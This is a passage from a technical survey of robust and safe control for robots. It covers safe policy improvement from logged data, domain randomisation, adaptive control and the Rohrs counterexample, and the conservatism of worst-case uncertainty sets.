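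That evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with different logs. Planning in the estimated model as if it were exact improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a disastrous policy because it exploited actions that appeared in the log only once or twice. The robust Markov decision process did even worse, because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe even when judged by the worst 1 per cent of runs, and it came close to the best policy when the log was large.

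### Lowering the threshold

Much of the threshold comes from the factor 2^|S|, which appears because the bound on the L1 error has to cover every set of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, asking first whether the plant went to state 1, then, if not, whether it went to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The threshold then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The questions appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change.

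In the 100-state example, this reduces the threshold from about 100 million samples per state and action to 21 million. A sharper bound for two-outcome events lowers it further, but it remains above 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible. In their grid experiment, when they set the thresholds to permit the same loss as standard SPIBB, the policy began to improve with about half as much data.

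*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools data from multiple states when the designer knows that the same probabilities apply in each. For example, if a foot is equally likely to slip in 50 states, data from all 50 contribute to one estimate. On two simulated benchmarks, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. But a wrong estimate affects every state that shares it, so the worst runs were worse than with standard SPIBB. Raising the threshold reduced this effect.

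They also discard actions that cannot be optimal under any transition probabilities, because even their best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. This step uses no data, and in some tests it reduced the amount of data required by up to a factor of 100. A more exact version took six hours to check one action in one state.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a gradual one, and improved both safety and average return in its experiments. But according to Wienhöft and colleagues, its guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

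### Unexplored actions, changing plants and continuous states

Many industrial controllers always take the same action in a given state. A log from such a controller contains no data on alternatives, so SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. Importance sampling gives a weight of zero to every run in which the candidate would have acted differently. The operator has to deliberately vary the actions, which can be costly or dangerous. If the controller tries an alternative on 1 per cent of visits to a state, collecting even 20 samples of it takes about 2,000 visits.

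Robust baseline regret can do better here because its uncertainty set need not come from the logged data. If a simulator's error is known to be small for an untried action, the designer can justify taking that action. The guarantee then depends again on the uncertainty set containing the true model.

All the log-based methods also assume that the plant will not change. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it does, and note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily for this reason. Suppose that in the friction example the motors wear out after logging, and on the worn plant the baseline earns 3 but the candidate earns 1. The designer could not detect this from a log recorded when the motors were new. If the designer had included the worn plant in the uncertainty set, the candidate's score would have been −2, and the designer would have kept the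 baseline or looked for another policy.

SPIBB has trouble with continuous states because a robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so every count is at most one. To count an action in the current state, Laroche and colleagues instead add up the similarity between that state and each recorded state in which the baseline took that action. A recorded state at distance d contributes 1 − d, or nothing if d is more than 1. Like the Lipschitz bounds, this assumes that nearby states respond alike and depends on the choice of units.

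One version of SPIBB, which the theorem does not cover, combined these approximate counts with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, using logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Ordinary training on the same logs produced a controller worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the average return, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved the average over the worst 10 per cent of runs.

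Other methods for learning from a fixed log also keep the policy close to actions that the data support. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common approaches: penalising the policy for departing from the logged behaviour, and training the value estimates to discourage unsupported actions. These methods can handle continuous states, but Wienhöft and colleagues point out that they often do not address whether the new policy reliably beats the baseline.

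Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, prove improvement guarantees for policies trained with a learned model of the environment, provided each update stays close enough to the current policy. Their algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. But the algorithm collects new data by running each updated policy, so the operator can't use it to approve a policy from old logs alone.

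An operator may also need a limit on accidents, which a comparison with the baseline does not provide. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one to SPIBB. They use the log to calculate an interval for each transition probability, then compute the worst-case chance that, after a given action, the plant can still reach its target without entering an unsafe state. If this chance is too low, they forbid the action. The operator must specify the unsafe states and know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. On four benchmarks, this generally improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with small logs.

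The battery, the car and the helicopter in these tests were simulated, and Thomas and colleagues' real data came from a website. The operator of a physical robot would face the lack of exploration, the wear and the continuous states all at once.

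## Training across many simulators: domain randomisation

A designer who has no controller running and no logged data may still know how the simulator could be wrong. For instance, the mass of a robot's leg might be uncertain by 10 per cent, and a friction coefficient might lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1. Trying other values in a simulator is much easier than testing on hardware. In domain randomisation, the designer draws new physical parameters at the start of each simulated run and trains one policy across all the runs. A policy that works in thousands of different simulators may also work on the plant.

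The method requires only a simulator with adjustable parameters. It does not compute an adversary, and the set of models need not be rectangular. Each drawn value holds for the whole run, so one friction coefficient can affect every state. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks for robots with too many states for exact planning. Designers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the randomised models are more likely to cover the plant.

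### The average and the worst case

Let ξ stand for the uncertain parameters, P_ξ for the simulator with those values, and ν for the distribution from which the designer draws them. Domain randomisation looks for the policy that solves

max over policies π of E[ J(π, P_ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ν.

A robust Markov decision process has a minimum over models in place of this average. The two objectives can favour different policies, as in this example with two simulators:

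| | Simulator 1 (weight 0.95) | Simulator 2 (weight 0.05) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | −20 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

B does better in the worst case, but A has the higher average as long as simulator 2 has a weight below 0.1. The choice therefore depends on a weight for which the designer may have little evidence. The weight is easiest to interpret for a fleet, where it is the share of robots that behave like simulator 2. If that share is 5 per cent, A is the better policy overall. A designer with one robot faces a 5 per cent risk that A will earn −20 on every run.

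A risk-weighted objective lies between the average and the worst case. The designer trains on the average return over the worst fraction α of draws, known in finance as conditional value at risk. This equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. For α of at least 0.05, policy A scores 10 − 1.5/α and policy B always scores 7, so the objective favours A when α is above 0.5 and B when it is below.

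Optimising the same objective is equivalent to optimising against an adversary who can multiply any simulator's weight by up to 1/α. At α = 0.5 the adversary can double the weight of simulator 2 to 0.1, the weight at which A and B tie. A designer can therefore choose α by estimating how wrong the weights might be. Small values of α require more simulation, because the policy learns from only a fraction α of the runs.

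### How widely to randomise

A policy trained on too narrow a range of parameters may fail outside that range, while too wide a range makes the policy overcautious. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) presents DORAEMON, an algorithm that sets the width automatically. It looks for the parameter distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of spread, for which the policy still succeeds with at least a chosen probability. The designer has to define success, for example as pushing a box to within a certain distance of a target.

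The algorithm alternates between training the policy and widening the distribution. It predicts the success rate under a wider distribution by reweighting existing training runs, which requires no extra simulation. It also limits the KL divergence between successive distributions. If the prediction is too high and the success rate falls below the required level, the algorithm moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.

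The success requirement helps when no policy can succeed at some parameter values. In one of Tiboni and colleagues' examples, a cart with limited force must stay in place on a frictionless slope of unknown angle. No policy can hold the cart on a steep enough slope, so a worst-case objective over all angles would be of little use for choosing between policies. DORAEMON stops widening the parameter range when failures become too frequent. But it limits only how often the policy fails, not how badly. If success meant a positive return, policy A would pass a 90 per cent requirement despite its return of −20. The algorithm also uses no data from the plant, so a wide final range does not show that the plant lies inside it.

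### From a good average to one plant

A high average return does not by itself guarantee a good return on a particular plant. Chen and colleagues, whose definition of the "sim-to-real gap" appeared in the first section, derive such a guarantee under strong assumptions. The plant must exactly match one of M simulators, from which the designer draws with equal probability. Training must find the policy with the best average return among all policies that can use the run's history. Finally, for any two states, some policy must be able to get from one to the other within D steps on average.

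The proof starts by supposing that some policy falls at most C short of the best possible return on every simulator. Its average shortfall is then at most C. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. Since no shortfall can be negative, its shortfall on any one of the M simulators is at most MC. With unequal weights, the limit is C divided by the plant's weight. If A and B were the only policies in the earlier example, B would never fall more than 3 short, so the limit for simulator 2 would be 3/0.05 = 60. A's actual shortfall there is 27.

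It remains to find a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that uses memory to work out which simulator it is in, an ability that the next section examines. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap of the randomised policy is at most

- DM³/δ⁴ if any two simulators differ by an L1 distance of at least δ at some state and action
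- D√(M³H) if some simulators may be nearly identical.

One of the three factors of M in the first bound comes from the argument above. Another comes from comparing the simulators in pairs and eliminating one each time. The third arises because the policy has to reach the state where two simulators differ but doesn't know which simulator's route leads there, so it may have to try all M. This bound depends on the run length H only through logarithms. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) later reduced that dependence from log³ H to log H in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*.

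The second bound grows with √H, so the loss per step approaches zero in long runs, whereas in the simulation lemma the loss can grow with H² because the policy never corrects for errors in its model. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can improve on √H in general. But the bound is useful only for very long runs. Even without the constants and logarithms, it falls below the maximum return only when H exceeds D²M³. With D = 10 and 50 decisions a second, that takes 33 minutes (100,000 steps) for ten simulators and 23 days for 100.

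The guarantee can fail completely if mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the first action chooses one of M doors, only one of which leads to reward, and the simulators differ in which door that is. The policy can only guess, and a wrong guess loses the whole return. A robot that cannot get up after a fall also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other.

In a large family of simulators, the one that matches the plant can be too rare to affect the trained policy. In another of their examples, a safe action always earns 0.5, while a second action earns 1 in one simulator and less than 0.25 in all the others. With 405 simulators and runs of 100 steps, trying the second action once loses at least 0.25 in each of 404 simulators, a total of at least 101, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The domain-randomised policy therefore never tries the second action,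 and it loses half the possible return if the plant matches the remaining simulator.

If the parameters vary continuously, M is infinite, so Chen and colleagues instead divide by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the plant. They also assume that the policy's return changes smoothly with the parameters near the plant. Suppose "close" means within a window covering a tenth of each parameter's range. With five independent, uniformly distributed parameters, the probability is one in 100,000. Doubling every range while keeping the window fixed makes it 32 times smaller, so the bound gets much worse as the designer adds parameters or widens the ranges.

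### Linear plants

Stronger results exist for linear plants with quadratic costs. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who uses N experiments to estimate the plant's coefficients and to construct an ellipsoid that contains the true coefficients with high probability. The designer can treat the estimate as exact, minimise the worst excess cost over the ellipsoid, or minimise the average cost over a uniform distribution on it.

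With enough data, randomising over the ellipsoid gives an excess cost of order tr(SF⁻¹)/N, where F measures the information from each experiment and S measures how sharply the cost responds to errors in the coefficients. Treating the estimate as exact achieves the same rate, which is the best possible. For the worst-case controller, the proven bound replaces the trace, a sum over all directions of error, with the number of coefficients times the size of the largest effect. If three directions contribute 4, 1 and 1, the trace is 6 and the replacement is 3 × 4 = 12. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the worst-case controller really is less efficient.

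This result does not show that randomising helps, because the general bound includes a term proportional to the variance of the sampled coefficients and is therefore smallest with no randomisation. Randomising over the ellipsoid preserves the optimal rate because the ellipsoid shrinks as data accumulate, whereas with a fixed range the variance term would never disappear.

The case for randomising is strongest when data are scarce. Suppose a plant multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, the controller subtracts k times the state, and the cost per step is the squared state plus 1,000 times the squared action. If the designer estimates the multiplier as 1.01 and treats the estimate as exact, the best k is 0.042. With that k, the state of the real plant grows by 0.8 per cent per step, so the loop is unstable.

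Suppose the designer averages over multipliers between 0.3 and 1.8. If k leaves a small share of these systems unstable, the average cost is infinite, so k must lie between 0.8 and 1.3. Any such k stabilises the plant. The average behaves like a worst case here because instability has infinite cost, whereas policy A's failure had a finite cost. But because the range is far too wide, the cost on the plant is at least six times the lowest possible. A range from 0.95 to 1.07 would only require k to exceed 0.07, and any such k would still stabilise the plant.

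Fujinami and colleagues found the same advantage in 500 repetitions with a three-state system. Both the randomised and the worst-case controllers stabilised it with fewer experiments than the controller that treated the estimate as exact. They could not prove this advantage for randomisation, because a controller that performs well on average might perform very badly near the true plant. Their theorem requires more data for randomisation than for treating the estimate as exact.

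The infinite costs also make training harder. Fujinami and colleagues leave out any sampled system that the current controller fails to stabilise, and they have no proof that their algorithm converges. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, start from a controller that stabilises every sampled system. At each iteration they calculate an improved controller and move only part of the way towards it. They prove that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable and, under a smoothness assumption, that the average cost falls. These guarantees cover only the sampled systems. The required starting controller may not exist. If the designer does not know whether a positive command pushes the state up or down, no single k stabilises both versions of the example above.

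### Fitting the distribution to data

A designer with recordings from the plant can use them to choose ν. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method that fits a Gaussian ν by choosing the mean and covariance that make the recorded transitions most probable. They assume that the plant belongs to the simulator family, that the simulators give the recorded transitions enough probability, and that the data distinguish the plant's parameters from all others. Under these assumptions, the fitted distribution shrinks towards the plant's true parameters as the data grow, and in the limit of unlimited data the method stops randomising.

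The proof gives no rate of convergence, so the designer cannot use it to decide how much randomisation to keep after 10,000 transitions. The data may also leave some parameters undetermined. If the robot never slipped, many friction coefficients may fit the recordings equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in this case the fitted distribution approaches the set of distributions that fit the data perfectly. That set can include one concentrated on a single, wrong coefficient, so a narrow fitted distribution is not evidence that the designer knows the friction.

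### When the plant lies outside the family

The bounds of Chen and colleagues do not apply if no choice of parameters reproduces the plant. The linear theory assumes the plant is linear and its measured state is complete. Fujinami and colleagues call robustness to such modelling errors a key explanation for the success of domain randomisation in robotics, but leave its theory to future work.

Fickinger and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the plant and the average model under the fitted distribution. The policy's suboptimality on the plant then exceeds its suboptimality in the average model by at most 2H²Δ. This bound is a form of the simulation lemma, so it too can exceed the largest possible loss. It also assumes that the policy was trained in the average model, which in effect redraws the parameters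 at every step, whereas domain randomisation normally draws them once per run.

Randomising one parameter can make a policy less tolerant of an error elsewhere. Suppose the motor in the linear example responds two steps late, and none of the simulators includes this delay. The plant is then stable only if k lies between 0.05 and 0.60. The best k for the plant without delay, 0.106, still stabilises it. But every k that stabilises the randomised range from 0.3 to 1.8 is at least 0.8, which makes the delayed plant unstable. Adding the delay to the simulators would reveal the problem, because no single k would then stabilise the whole range, but the designer would have to anticipate the delay.

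*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) allows a policy to stop, which avoids the need for assumptions about how the dynamics differ. The policy imitates an expert and stops when other policies that fit the expert's training data equally well would act differently. To choose these other policies, the method needs recordings of the states the expert visits on the new plant, but not of the expert's actions. The guarantee covers only performance before the policy stops, so it is of limited use for a walking robot that would fall if it stopped mid-stride.

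## Learning the plant during operation, compared with fixed worst-case policies

A policy with memory can use the plant's responses to work out which model it is facing. The version of Grand-Clément's toy robot in which p is either 0 or 1, so that one unknown stride always lands well and the other always stumbles, shows how much this can be worth. Rewards arrive at every second step, so with γ = 0.9 a robot that knew the right stride would earn

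γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1−γ²) = 4.74.

The best policy without memory, a coin toss before every stride, earns half of this, 2.37. A learning policy tosses a coin only once, then repeats a stride that landed and switches after one that stumbled. It earns γ/2 on average from the first stride and the full reward from every later one:

γ/2 + γ³/(1−γ²) = 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29.

If an adversary can choose p again before every stride, knowing everything that has happened so far but not the robot's next action, no policy can guarantee a return above 2.37, with or without memory. A robot that takes the long stride with probability x lands well with probability x when p = 1 and 1 − x when p = 0, and the adversary can always pick the smaller of the two, which is at most a half. The learning policy's return falls to 0.45, because its choices after the first stride are predictable and the adversary can make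 the robot stumble on every one of them.

| How p behaves | Coin toss before every stride | Learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, never changes | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| 0 or 1, swaps at random after one stride in ten | 2.37 | 3.90 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, never changes (worst case) | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| An adversary chooses again before every stride | 2.37 | 0.45 |

The tie in the third row occurs only at the worst value, p = 0.5. For every other constant p, the learning policy earns more than the coin toss (2.68 at p = 0.3, for example). A designer who compared only worst-case returns would see a tie and might discard the better policy.

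A fixed worst-case policy is the safer choice if conditions can worsen at any step. Learning is worthwhile if the plant stays roughly the same for long enough for the robot to identify it. How long that takes depends on the evidence. If p were either 0.4 or 0.6, the robot would need about 65 strides to tell which with 95 per cent confidence, but with γ = 0.9 the effective horizon covers only about five strides.

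### Adaptive control

Adaptive control adjusts a controller's coefficients while the plant is running. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces the field back about seven decades. One standard design makes the plant imitate a reference model that behaves as the designer wants. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = ax + u, where a is unknown, and the reference model is dx_m/dt = −3x_m + r, where r is the command. The controller u = θx + r would match the reference model exactly if θ were θ* = −3 − a. Since a is unknown, the controller adjusts θ according to the tracking error e = x − x_m:

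dθ/dt = −g x e,

where g sets the speed of adjustment. If x is positive and above its reference, θ falls and the controller pushes x down harder.

The stability proof uses V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2g), which combines the tracking error with the error in the coefficient. When we differentiate V, the terms containing the unknown θ* cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never increases, so both errors stay bounded, and for bounded commands the tracking error goes to zero. The designer doesn't need to know any limit on a. However, θ need not reach θ*, because the adjustment stops once the tracking error is zero.

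The first general proofs that adaptive controllers could work date from around 1980, according to *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017). A serious objection soon followed.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated a controller of this kind, designed on the assumption that the plant was 2/(s + 1). The simulated plant also contained a fast, well-damped component, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which barely affects slow signals. The controller was u = −ky + k_r r, where y is the measured output, and it adjusted both k and k_r during operation. The loop would be stable for every positive k without the fast component, but including it makes the loop unstable for any fixed k above about 17. The adjustment rule does not prevent k from exceeding that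 value.

The failure is easiest to see when the command is zero. The reference output is then also zero, so the tracking error is y and the rule becomes dk/dt = g y². The right-hand side is never negative, so k can only grow. It settles if y dies away, but a persistent disturbance prevents this, and k keeps growing until the loop becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues observed this with a constant disturbance. When they used a constant command and a disturbance oscillating at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation while k drifted towards instability. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so a disturbance half as large takes four times as long to destabilise the loop.

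A command can also cause the failure without a disturbance. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop's response lags by 180 degrees, so each correction has the wrong sign and increases the error. When the command oscillated at this frequency, the output and the gains grew steadily until the loop failed. At 8 radians per second, the lag was only 133 degrees and the simulation stayed stable.

The proofs did not cover these cases. They assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew how many more poles than zeros the plant had, which determines its lag at high frequencies. Real plants have additional, unmodelled lag at high frequencies. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a journal version under the same title, the editor noted that the paper had already prompted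 years of discussion.

### Robust adaptive control

*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* lists several of the small changes engineers made to the adjustment rule in response. A dead zone pauses the adjustment when the error is small enough to come from disturbances alone. Normalisation slows the adjustment when signals are large. σ-modification constantly pulls the coefficients back towards a fixed value. Projection keeps them inside a range chosen in advance. With projection, bounded noise typically produces a bounded state, and the loop tolerates some unmodelled dynamics and some change over time.

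Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, prove that projection is enough for the scalar plant above, for any bounded command and any starting state. If a lies between −1 and 1, the ideal θ lies between −4 and −2, so the controller must be able to use gains of up to 4. If the plant also contains the fast component from the Rohrs example, any fixed gain between 1 and about 26 stabilises it for every a in that range, so the limit can be anywhere between 4 and about 26. In the proof, a large error quickly drives the gain to its limit, where the loop behaves almost like a fixed, stable one, and the error then shrinks. The theorem doesn't cover sensor disturbances, but the limit also stops the slow drift before the gain reaches an unstable value.

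This reply still relies partly on the worst-case approach, because to choose the limit, the designer has to know that a fixed controller at that limit would stabilise every plant in a set, including its unmodelled dynamics. The theorem also guarantees only that the error stays bounded, and the bound may be large. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, extends the approach to linear plants whose full state is measured. More generally, *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with unmodelled dynamics and constraints, the guarantees are not global, so they hold only under restrictions such as a limited range of starting states.

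The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) advises engineers to make the underlying linear controller robust before adding adaptation. It also covers switching between multiple models, which combines robustness with adaptation. The engineer designs a robust controller for each of several models, and the system switches to the controller whose model best predicts recent measurements.

### Policies that infer the plant from recent motion

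Reinforcement learning offers another way to adapt, with all training done in simulation. In explicit system identification, the policy receives the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction and mass, as additional inputs. A second network learns to estimate those parameters from recent motion, and on the plant its estimates replace the true values. But different parameters can produce the same motion. A robot may slow down because its load is heavier or because its motors are weaker, and the network cannot distinguish these causes from the motion alone.

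Rapid motor adaptation does not have to separate such causes. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed it in *RMA* for a 12 kg four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. In simulation, one network compresses 17 physical parameters into eight numbers, which the policy uses along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the eight numbers only have to capture what should change the robot's actions. A third network then learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. During this stage the robot walks using these imperfect predictions, so the training data include the stumbles they cause. On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and uses the latest prediction, which the third network updates ten times a second.

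In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs, compared with 56.5 per cent for explicit system identification and 62.4 per cent for a domain-randomised policy that did not adapt. A policy given the true parameters reached 76.2 per cent, so the half-second of history supplied most of the useful information. The simulated parameters changed about once a second on average, so the method needs the plant to stay the same for a fraction of a second, not for a whole run, as in the second row of the toy robot's table.

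Kumar and colleagues ran five indoor hardware trials per method. The adaptive robot crossed foam and a mattress every time, stepped down 15 cm in 80 per cent of trials and carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. With the adaptation network switched off, it rarely fell but stopped making progress with loads above 8 kg. This comparison is biased towards adaptation, because the policy had learned to rely on an input that was no longer being updated. Kumar and colleagues did not test the domain-randomised policy on hardware, to avoid damaging the robot, so the evidence that adaptation beats a policy trained to work without it comes only from simulation.

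A recurrent policy, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can learn to adapt without a separate identification network. Domain randomisation encourages this adaptation if the parameters stay fixed during each run. For example, if half the simulated toy robots have p = 0 and half have p = 1, the best policy with memory has an average return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory. Ordinary training to maximise average return therefore rewards learning from the first stride.

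An early example on hardware was OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent policy in simulation, widening the range of simulator parameters as the policy improved. The best policy averaged 26.8 cube flips and face turns per trial and completed the full sequence of 43 in two of ten trials. A policy trained on a narrower, hand-chosen range averaged 1.8. These hardware trials compared training ranges and did not test whether memory improved performance.

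The evidence that the hand learned during a run comes from simulation. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about four seconds each. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they kept the memory but changed the physics, the policy failed more often than after losing its memory, presumably because it kept using actions suited to the old physics. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger than average. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of a run but passed 80 per cent within a few seconds. For the cube's mass, which mattered less for this task, its accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent.

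In both systems, the network weights stay fixed on the real robot. Rapid motor adaptation also uses only the last half-second of motion, so a small persistent error can't accumulate indefinitely as it did in the Rohrs example. But an unmodelled lag can still make a correction arrive with the wrong sign, and neither system has a stability proof.

In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a network to infer a compressed description of the plant from recorded transitions. Their method predicts the whole distribution of future rewards and safety costs, not just the averages, so the policy can start out cautious and take more risk as its estimate of the plant improves. They also prove that if two plants call for different actions in the same state, and the wrong action loses at least δ, then a policy that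 uses only the current state must lose at least δ/2 on one of the plants, however much training data it has.

Their network turns each transition into a Gaussian estimate of the description and multiplies the estimates together. The variance of the product shrinks with every additional transition, even when the transitions contradict one another, so a narrow estimate is not evidence that the plant resembles any of the training simulators.

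### When learning comes too late or has too little data

Learning during operation doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal. Suppose the toy robot also has a cautious stride that always earns 0.6 but gives no information about the other two. Using it every time guarantees 2.84, less than the 4.29 from learning. Now suppose a stumble breaks the robot and ends all future rewards. The learning policy has an even chance of choosing the wrong stride first, so its guarantee falls to 2.37, below the cautious stride's 2.84.

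Both robots showed signs of this problem. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden falls on stairs, or several legs catching on rocks, sometimes led to failures. Their robot had no camera, so it could react to an obstacle only after touching it. Akkaya and colleagues observed that the real hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, probably before the policy had identified the cube's dynamics, though they did not measure this.

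Learning also requires informative data. Rohrs and colleagues note that adaptive controllers identify the true coefficients only if the command is "sufficiently rich", roughly meaning that it contains enough different frequencies. In their example, a constant command produces the right steady output whenever k_r = k + 0.5. The data therefore look the same with gains of 1 and 1.5 as with gains of 10 and 10.5, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line k_r = k + 0.5 until the loop becomes unstable.

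Sometimes the missing information doesn't matter, as with the mass of the cube, but it can become important when the task changes. A robot standing still on a dry floor learns little about how much grip it would have when running, and nothing about a patch of ice ahead.

### Shrinking the uncertainty set

A controller can learn and still keep its worst-case guarantee by removing models from the uncertainty set when measurements rule them out, as the adaptive tubes in the section on model predictive control do. If the plant starts in the set and doesn't change, and the controller discards only models that the data contradict, the plant stays in the set. Removing models can't lower a policy's worst-case return over the set, and may raise it.

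In the previous section's example, the plant multiplied its state x by an unknown θ between 0.3 and 1.8, so the controller's gain k had to lie between 0.8 and 1.3. Suppose a disturbance of at most 0.1 also acts at each step. One exact measurement of the next state then determines θ to within 0.1/|x|. If x = 1 and the measurement shows that θ is between 0.95 and 1.15, any k between 0.15 and 1.95 is enough, so the designer can choose a much smaller gain.

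But if x is 0.1, the same measurement determines θ only to within 1, which rules out little or nothing. A controller that keeps the state close to zero therefore learns very little. The designer can add small test movements, but they reduce performance somewhat and may bring the plant closer to its limits.

If θ can drift by up to 0.01 per step, the designer also has to widen the interval by 0.01 at each end before using the next measurement. After ten steps without useful data, an interval of 0.95 to 1.15 grows to 0.85 to 1.25. Without this widening, the controller could rule out the true plant and lose the guarantee.

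### Stopping when the policies disagree

The stopping method by Goel and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, halts the robot when other policies that fit the expert's demonstrations would act differently. The robot needs to consult only a small group of these policies, called validators.

A small group is enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw K validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution. Each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the robot's policy on a given run, so the chance that the extra policy disagrees strictly before all the validators is at most 1/(K + 1), or 5 per cent for 19 validators. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this bound to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own. To do so, they draw the validators at random from a distribution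 that they compute from recordings of the expert on the new plant.

The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run. For deterministic policies, the chance of stopping unnecessarily in the training environment and the loss before stopping on the new plant both shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs recorded in each environment. The number of runs needed to check every step separately would grow with the square of the run's length.

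The loss here is relative to what the expert would have achieved on the new plant. If the expert's gait causes a fall on ice, a policy that copies it perfectly will fall too, and the validators will not flag the policy.

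## How much performance does worst-case protection cost?

Critics of fixed worst-case policies complain that they give up too much performance. The usual target is the rectangular set, which lets the adversary choose the worst case separately in every state, even when one physical parameter affects them all. Suppose a robot has to complete ten stages in a row. Five succeed with probability 0.9 + δ and the other five with probability 0.9 − δ, where δ depends on joint friction and lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The robot completes all ten with probability

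(0.9 + δ)⁵(0.9 − δ)⁵ = (0.81 − δ²)⁵.

The probability of succeeding at all ten stages is 0.349 in the nominal model, where δ = 0. When δ is the same at every stage, this probability never falls below 0.343, because friction that makes five stages harder makes the other five easier. A rectangular adversary can choose δ separately at each stage, so it can lower the chance of success at every stage to 0.85. The worst-case probability then falls to 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197.

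A floor that is too low reduces the robot's performance only when the designer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose a simpler method succeeds with probability 0.25 whatever the friction. A rectangular planner selects it because 0.25 is above the floor of 0.197, but for any constant friction in the range, this choice lowers the chance of success by more than a quarter. Engineers call this kind of loss conservatism.

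With one unknown parameter, the designer can find a policy's true floor by trying many values of δ. This search becomes impractical with many parameters, and for general uncertainty sets, even a fixed policy's floor can be NP-hard to compute. Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty sets that link the states but remain tractable.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study sets in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of r shared distributions, called factors:

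P(s′ | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), with the sum running over the factors i.

The designer knows the weights uᵢ, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. The adversary picks each factor wᵢ from its own set, independently of the others, which makes the uncertainty set r-rectangular. In a medical model, the factors might represent genetics or the physiology of a disease, so a change in one factor affects many health states. If the reward does not depend on the next state, a version of robust value iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time, and that policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

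However, the shared factors restrict the adversary less than they seem to. The equivalence result by Grand-Clément and colleagues, mentioned earlier, implies that with such rewards, every policy without memory has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over the smallest rectangular set containing it. For a given list of next-state values, the choice of a factor that gives the lowest average value is the worst one for every state and action that uses that factor, because the weights are never negative. One shared choice therefore does as much damage to a policy without memory as separate choices would.

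Any factor set that contains all the constant-friction models in the ten-stage example must therefore have a floor of 0.197 or less. A factor set cannot represent a parameter that helps in one state whenever it hurts in another. If the reward depends on the next state, the equivalence can fail, but the fast algorithm can fail too. Grand-Clément proves that computing a policy's floor is then NP-hard, even with a single factor.

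### Limits on the number of deviations

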